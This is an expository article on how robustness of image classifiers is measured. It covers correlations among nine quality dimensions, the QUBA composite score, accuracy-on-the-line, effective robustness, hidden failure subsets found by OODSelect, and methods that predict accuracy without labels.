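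Psychologists use the same reasoning to check tests of traits they cannot observe directly. A new anxiety questionnaire should rank people in roughly the same order as established ones (convergent validity), but not in the same order as a vocabulary test (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings by accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, supposedly a measure of social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject. Two scores can therefore agree because of how researchers calculate them.

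### Nine measures of 326 classifiers

Hesse and colleagues measured 326 ImageNet models on nine dimensions, in one of the largest comparisons of this kind for image classifiers.

| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of clean ImageNet images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two attacks, divided by clean accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Average accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy |
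| Robustness to shifted inputs | Accuracy on renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes, divided by clean accuracy |
| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers (lower is better) |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, combined with the same figure for average confidence |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when the background comes from another class |
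| Shape bias | Share of answers that follow shape when shape and texture point to different classes |
| Size | Number of parameters (lower is better) |

The two attacks are ten-step projected gradient descent and a simpler single-step method, both with $\varepsilon$ set to 8/255. A typical test image for shape bias shows a cat with an elephant's skin, and only answers of "cat" or "elephant" count.

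To compare two dimensions, Hesse and colleagues rank all the classifiers on each and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between classifier $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ classifiers, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the classifiers rank in the same order on both dimensions, −1 means the orders are opposite, and 0 means no tendency either way. For example, if four classifiers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one dimension and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other, the correlation is 0.6. The table shows the main results, with "n.s." for correlations that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

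| | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Robustness to shifted inputs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Adversarial robustness | | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Corruption robustness | 0.01 (n.s.) | | 0.80 | 0.08 (n.s.) |
| Class balance | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Object focus | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
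| Shape bias | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Corruption robustness and robustness to shifted inputs agree closely, and both tend to be higher in classifiers with better accuracy, class balance and object focus. Adversarial robustness also rises with accuracy and object focus, but it is not significantly correlated with the other two kinds of robustness or with calibration. With 326 classifiers, even a correlation of about 0.11 would be significant, so a shortage of data does not explain this result.

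Calibration also behaves differently from the other measures. Since a higher calibration error is worse, its positive correlations mean that classifiers with better class balance tend to have less trustworthy confidence scores. This may be partly due to how Hesse and colleagues define class balance, as the geometric mean of an accuracy score and a confidence score. A classifier that gave every image the same low confidence would get a perfect 1 for confidence, so even with 0.80 for accuracy, its class balance would be 0.89. Vision-language models, which match images to class names written as text, average 0.90 on class balance, compared with 0.79 for similar standard classifiers. Their calibration error is more than seven times as high, so at least some of their apparent fairness may come from uniformly low confidence.

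### Changing only the training

Correlations across hundreds of classifiers mix differences in architecture, training data and training method, so Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups. They compared 11 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar architectures. They also compared 19 ordinary classifiers with versions trained by three published recipes, A1, A2 and A3. These recipes combine a different training objective with altered images and newer optimisation methods, and run for 600, 300 and 100 passes through the training data, respectively.

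| | Ordinary (11) | Adversarially trained (11) | Ordinary (19) | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| The same, using AutoAttack | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Robustness to shifted inputs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
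| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.0044 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.0048 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Adversarial training quadrupled adversarial robustness and barely changed the other two kinds of robustness. Only its effects on accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias are significant at the 5% level. The shape bias result shows why the correlations shouldn't be read as causes. Across all 326 classifiers, those with a stronger shape bias tend to perform better on shifted inputs, but adversarial training greatly increased shape bias with almost no gain in robustness to shifted inputs.

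Other changes improved several dimensions together. Hesse and colleagues compared 25 ordinary classifiers with counterparts that had first learned from unlabelled images and then trained fully on ImageNet. On average, the counterparts had higher accuracy (0.84 versus 0.81), adversarial robustness (0.24 versus 0.16) and robustness to shifted inputs (0.73 versus 0.58). However, the gain in adversarial robustness depends on the choice of attack.

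### Which results survive a stronger attack?

Hesse and colleagues chose the two simpler attacks because almost every ordinary classifier scores near zero under AutoAttack, which leaves little to compare. They repeated the analysis with AutoAttack in an appendix and concluded that nearly all their findings held. The two protocols rank the classifiers similarly but far from identically, with a correlation of 0.64. Under AutoAttack, adversarial robustness still does not correlate significantly with corruption robustness or robustness to shifted inputs.

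Adversarial training also still helps under the stronger attack, but the apparent benefit of the A1 recipe shrinks from 35 points to 2. The simple attacks probably exaggerated that benefit because they often miss successful alterations on these networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that longer training moves decision boundaries away from the images, but if that were the main reason for the gain, most of it should have remained under the stronger attack. The gain from learning on unlabelled images disappears, with both groups scoring 0.07.

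In the appendix, adversarially trained classifiers score higher under AutoAttack than under the simple attacks, although AutoAttack is stronger. Hesse and colleagues don't give AutoAttack's perturbation budget, but a smaller budget than the simple attacks had, such as the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, would explain the difference. They also list the same figures under both protocols for their comparison of convolutional networks and Transformers. This looks like a copying error, so we can't use the appendix to confirm that Transformers resist attacks better.

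### Doubtful corruption scores and misleading ratios

A more serious problem is that the A1 to A3 comparison includes strange corruption scores. A ResNet-50 trained with A1 has a clean accuracy of 80% and a corruption robustness of 0.05, which implies it gets only 4% of corrupted images right. The much older and weaker AlexNet gets 19% right by the same calculation. Some ordinary classifiers have equally strange scores. Three RegNet networks, with 19, 21 and 39 million parameters, have almost the same clean accuracy, but their corruption robustness is 0.55, 0.02 and 0.57.

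A likely explanation is that the evaluation prepared the images differently for some networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, warn that inconsistent resizing and cropping has made some published results impossible to compare. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, 57 of the 326 classifiers use the A1 to A3 recipes, and these score high under simple attacks but very low on corrupted and shifted images. They probably lower the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness and raise the one between robustness to corruptions and to shifted inputs, so 0.01 and 0.80 are best read as rough estimates.

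Dividing accuracy on shifted images by clean accuracy can favour the less accurate classifier, and it also changes a conclusion. Hesse and colleagues conclude from a rise in the average ratio, from 0.60 to 0.63, that adversarial training improves robustness to shifted inputs. However, multiplying each group's average ratio by its clean accuracy gives roughly 49% accuracy on shifted images for the ordinary classifiers and 47% for the adversarially trained ones.

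Gavrikov and Keuper's own experiment avoids both difficulties. They tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, prepared the images identically for all of them, and compared plain accuracies. Most of their benchmarks agreed with one another, but accuracy under attack did not correlate with most of the rest. In a series of networks adversarially trained with increasing $\ell_2$ budgets, accuracy under attack rose from 19% to 64%, while accuracy on corrupted images stayed between 41% and 42%. Their attack used a very small budget of 0.5/255, so the result may not extend to stronger attacks. It does show that ratios and faulty corruption scores alone don't explain the lack of correlation.

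### Why earlier studies found a link

There is a theoretical reason to expect some connection between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines both in terms of a single error set $E$, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the chance that a corrupted image falls outside $E$, and adversarial robustness is the chance that an ordinary image lies more than $\varepsilon$ away from $E$.

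For random noise, the two probabilities are closely related. Suppose the boundary of $E$ is flat near some image, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel value causes an error 1% of the time. The boundary must then be $2.33\sigma$ from the image. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noise pattern is about $388\sigma$ long, so an attacker can cause an error with a far smaller change. Training that reduces noise errors to 0.1% moves the boundary to $3.09\sigma$ and makes an attack slightly harder.

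Fog moves an image a long way in a particular direction, so pushing the decision boundary back a little, as adversarial training does, may not help. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can strongly reduce corruption robustness, especially for fog and changes in contrast.

That result contradicts two earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, other researchers had found that adversarial training could improve corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported that a defence called adversarial logit pairing also improved corruption robustness, but later work found that it did not increase adversarial robustness. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are correlated.

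The choice of classifiers explains some of the remaining disagreement. Hesse and colleagues cite *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) for a positive correlation of adversarial robustness with both corruption robustness and robustness to shifted inputs. In a similar pool of classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, respectively. But one of the main findings from Liu and colleagues' 55 models is that, for a given architecture, adversarial training improved resistance to attacks and reduced accuracy on most of the shifted datasets.

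Both patterns can be true. Newer architectures and larger training sets may improve all three scores, whereas adversarial training improves one and somewhat lowers the others. The overall correlation then depends on how many classifiers of each kind are in the pool. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial robustness correlates negatively with the other two scores among convolutional networks and positively among Transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet data. That group includes all 57 of the A1 to A3 networks with doubtful scores.

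The effect of adversarial training on calibration also depends on which models are compared. In three older networks, it reduced one standard measure of calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. Across the 11 matched pairs, calibration became slightly worse, although the change was not significant at the 5% level.

Corruption tests are not a dependable substitute for new data either. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares robustness to artificial corruptions and attacks with effective robustness, which is accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy on familiar data would predict. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.61. The two highest are between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on sets of video frames, so corruption tests may be informative for some changes of data source and nearly useless for others.

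### Combining the measures in one score

Hesse and colleagues also propose a way to combine their nine dimensions, called the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy). It expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average classifier, and then takes a weighted mean:

$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

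Here $s_i$ is the classifier's result on dimension $i$, $w_i$ is that dimension's weight, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the results across the 326 classifiers, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. Calibration error and size count negatively. By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four dimensions 1 each, for a total of 6.

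Two of the three highest-scoring classifiers, Hiera-B-Plus and ConvNeXtV2-B, show how much the weights matter. The average calibration error is 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. Doubling the weight on calibration counts each classifier's calibration result twice in its weighted sum and raises the total weight to 7.

| | Hiera-B-Plus | ConvNeXtV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Default QUBA score | 1.03 | 0.96 |
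| Weighted sum (score × 6) | 6.18 | 5.76 |
| Calibration error | 0.0130 | 0.0023 |
| Calibration in standard deviations | −3.15 | +0.81 |
| QUBA score with calibration counted twice | 0.43 | 0.94 |

Hiera-B-Plus ranks first under the default weights but falls far behind when the weight on calibration is doubled. Its default score comes almost entirely from class balance, on which it is more than five standard deviations above average. Since its calibration is poor, this may be another case of low confidence being mistaken for fairness.

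The measurement protocol can matter more than the weights. When Hesse and colleagues replaced their simple attacks with AutoAttack, most classifiers scored close to zero on adversarial robustness, and the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained classifier with a robustness of 0.73 was then 23 standard deviations above the mean. One such network, a ConvNeXt-B, rose from a QUBA score of 0.34 to 1.45. The new top five were all adversarially trained and had below-average accuracy. Hesse and colleagues take this to suggest that AutoAttack does not suit their benchmark. The result also reveals a weakness in the QUBA formula, which gives very large influence to any dimension on which most classifiers are equally bad.

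### A composite or a profile?

A composite score has practical advantages. Someone who needs a classifier must choose one, and a formula with stated weights is easier to criticise than an unexplained preference. QUBA also uses fixed means and standard deviations, so researchers can add a new classifier without changing the scores of the old ones, which would not be possible with average ranks. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 classifiers, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

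The choice of weights matters because the nine dimensions do not all agree closely. The weights determine how much of a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. By default, 43 million fewer parameters count as much as three more percentage points of accuracy or a gain of 0.33 in adversarial robustness. Few users would accept all of these trade-offs. A hospital with plenty of computing power might not care about model size, and a company whose filter faces determined attackers might accept no reduction in adversarial robustness.

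Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and recommended measuring the components of a complex concept separately. They accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure of a concept is adequate. This would justify combining several attacks into one measure of adversarial robustness, but it gives much less support to combining adversarial robustness and parameter counts in one score.

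Choosing between classifiers using separate scores still requires a rule. One option is to set a minimum for each essential requirement, reject any classifier that misses one, and use weights only to rank the rest. The recycling plant could require that at least 45 of its 50 daily batteries reach the human sorter. It would have to measure this itself, because QUBA does not cover the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so no choice of weights would penalise a classifier that lets batteries through. Hesse and colleagues left detection out because the results depend on which detection method accompanies the classifier.

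## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy under shift?

Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images only modestly predicted robustness to shifted inputs, but they measured that robustness relative to clean accuracy. Someone who wants to use a classifier with a new camera or in a new hospital cares about its absolute accuracy there, which ordinary test accuracy often predicts very well. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether this holds for every kind of input.

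### A straight line through thousands of classifiers

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks. They tested each one on held-out data from its training source and on shifted data, then plotted one accuracy against the other. The points lay close to a straight line once both axes used the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which is the inverse of

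$$\Phi(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-u^2/2}\, du$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so a one-point gain in accuracy changes the converted value more near 100% than near 50%.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy for which the line accounts.

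| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a close imitation of the original test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes in ImageNet photographs | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
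| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Other camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Other camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy under shift was usually lower than accuracy on familiar data, but by a predictable amount. Longer training, more data from the same source and different training settings changed both accuracies, but models almost always stayed on the same line relating the two.

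Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

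A shift then multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also moves the class centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

When inputs have thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier falls near a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% drops to 91.9%, and 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

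This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. If the shift alters a feature they rely on, the last term can be large and will differ between classifiers.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data did not follow a clear line. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour tissue in images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation across pixels as the images, as the theory predicts.

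### Effective robustness

The line makes it harder to credit a training method with improving robustness. If the method raises accuracy on shifted data, it may only have moved the classifier along the line, as more data from the original source would have done. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that the line predicts:

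$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a function that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and $\rho$ is the classifier's effective robustness. They fitted $\beta$ to 78 ImageNet classifiers trained without any special effort to make them robust. The fit used the logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the accuracy scale much as the probit does.

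They give the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If the baseline is the probit line with slope 0.7, it predicts shifted accuracies of 72.2% and 81.5%, so the classifiers' effective robustness is +2.8 and −5.5 percentage points, respectively. The second classifier is still the better choice for shifted data because its accuracy there is one point higher.

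Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness did not improve it on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and unreliable. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points.

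A model can also have high effective robustness but low accuracy. On a test that scores models by their worst result across several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted from familiar data. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version.

### What the line seemed to show about spurious correlations

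A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by looking for grass or sand. Relying on the background raises its accuracy on familiar photographs but lowers it on photographs of cows on sand. If classifiers differed mainly in how much they relied on such features, those with the highest accuracy on familiar data would have the lowest accuracy under shift.

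Because the lines sloped upwards, many researchers concluded that spurious correlations rarely do much harm in practice. Results on the DomainBed benchmark seemed to support them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A classifier is trained on all domains but one and tested on the remaining one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods and found that ordinary training did as well as methods designed for unfamiliar domains. WILDS, the benchmark that includes Camelyon17, extends such tests to shifts from real applications, including medical images, satellite images and text.

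Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), suspected that the choice of models in earlier studies had hidden cases where accuracy under shift falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also trained versions with an added penalty that pushed them to use different features from one another. Among versions of a single network, higher accuracy on familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy on the new one. The trend disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and included only versions trained without the penalty for ten passes.

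Four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns, in which accuracy under shift falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. One of these, Waterbirds, deliberately reverses the link between birds and backgrounds, but another consists of real paper abstracts from different years. On such data, a developer who keeps the model version with the highest familiar accuracy will miss the one that works best under shift.

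### Benchmarks that do not punish a spurious correlation

Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift may depend as much on the choice of test data as on the choice of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of models relying on a spurious correlation. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same research, states that such a shift must either reverse the spurious correlation or make it sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

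A small example shows why a slight weakening is not enough. Suppose each input has two features, and each feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The shift leaves the core feature unchanged but shrinks the spurious feature's averages to a fraction $a$ of their original values. Under the shift, a classifier that uses only the core feature still has accuracy $\Phi(1)$, and one that adds the two features has accuracy $\Phi\big((1+a)/\sqrt{2}\big)$.

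| Remaining strength of the spurious link ($a$) | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (no link) | 84% | 76% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

The classifier that uses the spurious feature is more accurate as long as the feature's link to the label keeps more than about 41% of its strength. A benchmark with $a = 0.7$ would therefore rank it first, even though its accuracy would fall to chance if the link reversed.

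Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts cannot reveal reliance on spurious correlations. They show that a benchmark satisfying their conditions should not have a strong positive correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined did have one, so they conclude that those datasets are unsuitable for judging whether a training method removes spurious correlations. If they are right, ordinary training's good results on DomainBed are weak evidence that the specialised methods have no benefit.

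In ColoredMNIST, an artificial set of coloured digits, colour is correlated with the label in two domains, and the correlation reverses in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains and did poorly in the third. However, the amount of training data can affect how much a spurious feature lowers accuracy under shift. In a ColoredMNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ordinary training on 500 images reached 69% under shift, against 82% for a reference model that used grey images. With 2,000 training images, ordinary training reached 90% and the reference model 93%.

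A strong positive linear correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift suggests that a benchmark fails the conditions, but the lack of one does not prove that it meets them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can be enough to make the correlation negative. Miller and colleagues suspected that Camelyon17 results vary so much partly because many of its images come from the same slides and resemble one another.

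Many existing benchmarks use real shifts. If spurious links seldom reverse in practice, the upward line reflects real conditions, and ordinary training is a sensible way to achieve high average accuracy. But high average accuracy is less reassuring where a rare failure is serious. Stanford HAI describes a classifier that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The classifier would also appear accurate at a second hospital that X-rays mostly treated patients, yet it could miss collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, who need it most because nobody has found their condition yet.

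### Searching for subsets where better classifiers do worse

Existing test sets may already include patients like these, but too few or too varied to affect the overall trend. Suppose one classifier is more accurate than another on familiar data. On a shifted set of 1,000 images, it is 3 points less accurate on 770 of them and 20 points more accurate on the other 230. Its overall accuracy is then about 2 points higher, so accuracy on the shifted set still rises with accuracy on familiar data, even though this classifier does worse on most of the shifted images.

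Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets. They first train many classifiers and record $Z_{ij} = 1$ if classifier $i$ is right about shifted image $j$, and 0 otherwise. A subset of $S$ images is a list of zeros and ones, $s$, with $s_j = 1$ for each selected image. The accuracy of classifier $i$ on the subset is

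$$\mathrm{acc}^{s}_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\, s_j$$

The goal is the subset with the lowest correlation between this accuracy and familiar accuracy, both after the probit transform. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

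The first term favours images that weaker classifiers get right more often than stronger ones. The second keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and Salaudeen and colleagues repeat the search for many values of $S$.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers per dataset, with different architectures, settings and pretraining. They used 60% of the classifiers to search for subsets of images, 20% to choose among the results, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations they report. For each dataset, the table lists the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. It also gives the correlations for random subsets of the same size and for the same number of images that classifiers most often got wrong.

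| Dataset (shifted images) | All images | Subset size | Selected | Random | Most often wrong | Selected, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (71,433) | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (52,823) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (146,722) | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (2,656) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
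| Camelyon, hospital 4 (129,838) | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (6,122) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS (3,929) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets. For the X-rays, the classifiers had to say whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from another institution. On a smaller subset of 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.99.

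### Would such a search always find something?

There are so many possible subsets of 71,433 images that some would show an inverse correlation by chance for any fixed group of classifiers. The best answer to this objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues used different classifiers for the search and the final test, since a chance pattern should not carry over to classifiers that had no part in the search. They also tried a stricter separation, using different families of architectures for the two stages. The inverse correlation on chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

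Random subsets keep roughly the correlation of the full set, so the reversal does not come from using fewer images. The PACS results are also reassuring. The method found only 250 sketches there, and it should have found more if it could produce a reversal in any dataset. Even for those 250, the standard error is 0.17 and the rank correlation is positive.

The comparison with the images most often classified wrongly is meant to rule out the explanation that the selected images are simply hard or mislabelled. Mislabelled images alone can produce an inverse correlation, because a better classifier is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the correlation for the most often misclassified images is near zero. But many of the zeros come from small subsets, which probably contain only images that every classifier got wrong, so there are no differences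 in accuracy to correlate. In larger subsets, the correlation reached −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for Camelyon's hospital 5.

On chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for the 30,000 selected images and 0.26 for the 30,000 most often misclassified, so difficulty cannot account for the main result. The differences are similarly large for CivilComments and Camelyon's hospital 4. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the differences at the subset sizes in the table are about as large as the standard errors, so hard images may explain much of the pattern there. The difference is clearer in smaller subsets of Terra Incognita, where the correlation was −0.77 for 1,000 selected images and −0.24 for the 1,000 most often misclassified.

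Another of the results looks doubtful under rank correlation, which is less sensitive than ordinary correlation to a few unusually weak classifiers. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but not for the 60,000 selected images from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is +0.28. The same sensitivity affects some of the upward lines. On all the Terra Incognita images, the ordinary correlation is 0.89, but the rank correlation is only 0.60.

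None of these checks identifies the cause of a reversal. The X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines as well as in their scanners and patients, so a classifier that learned one set of labelling habits very well could do worse under another without using any spurious feature of the image. Vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks did not show the reversal. Their accuracy on the selected X-rays rose with their accuracy on the four familiar collections, with a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that the reversal depends on what classifiers learn from the training collections, but that could be either labelling habits or spurious features. Some of the images may also have been in the vision-language models' training data.

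The selected X-rays are also hard to describe. A group of pleural conditions appears in 68% of them, a real but modest increase over the 61% for all the shifted X-rays. Without a description, a hospital cannot tell whether its next patient belongs to the subset, so methods that find and describe failing slices have to do more than sort a fixed list of images. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost, since even a value of −0.99 is compatible with a drop of one percentage point from the weakest classifier to the strongest.

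### Predicting accuracy without labels

OODSelect and fitting a line both require the correct label for every shifted image. A hospital considering a classifier usually has plenty of its own images but no labels for them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models.

Four of the methods did relatively well overall:

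- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled familiar data to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier is 90% accurate there, the threshold is the value that 90% of its confidence scores exceed. If only 75% of its scores exceed that value on the new images, the predicted accuracy is 75%.
- Neighbourhood invariance (NI) measures how often the answer stays the same when the program slightly alters an image.
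- Agreement uses the share of images on which different classifiers give the same answer. This share often follows a line much like the one for accuracy.
- COTT compares the mix of predicted labels on the new data with the mix of true labels on familiar data.

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across classifiers. They counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

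| Shifted dataset | ATC | NI | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
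| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

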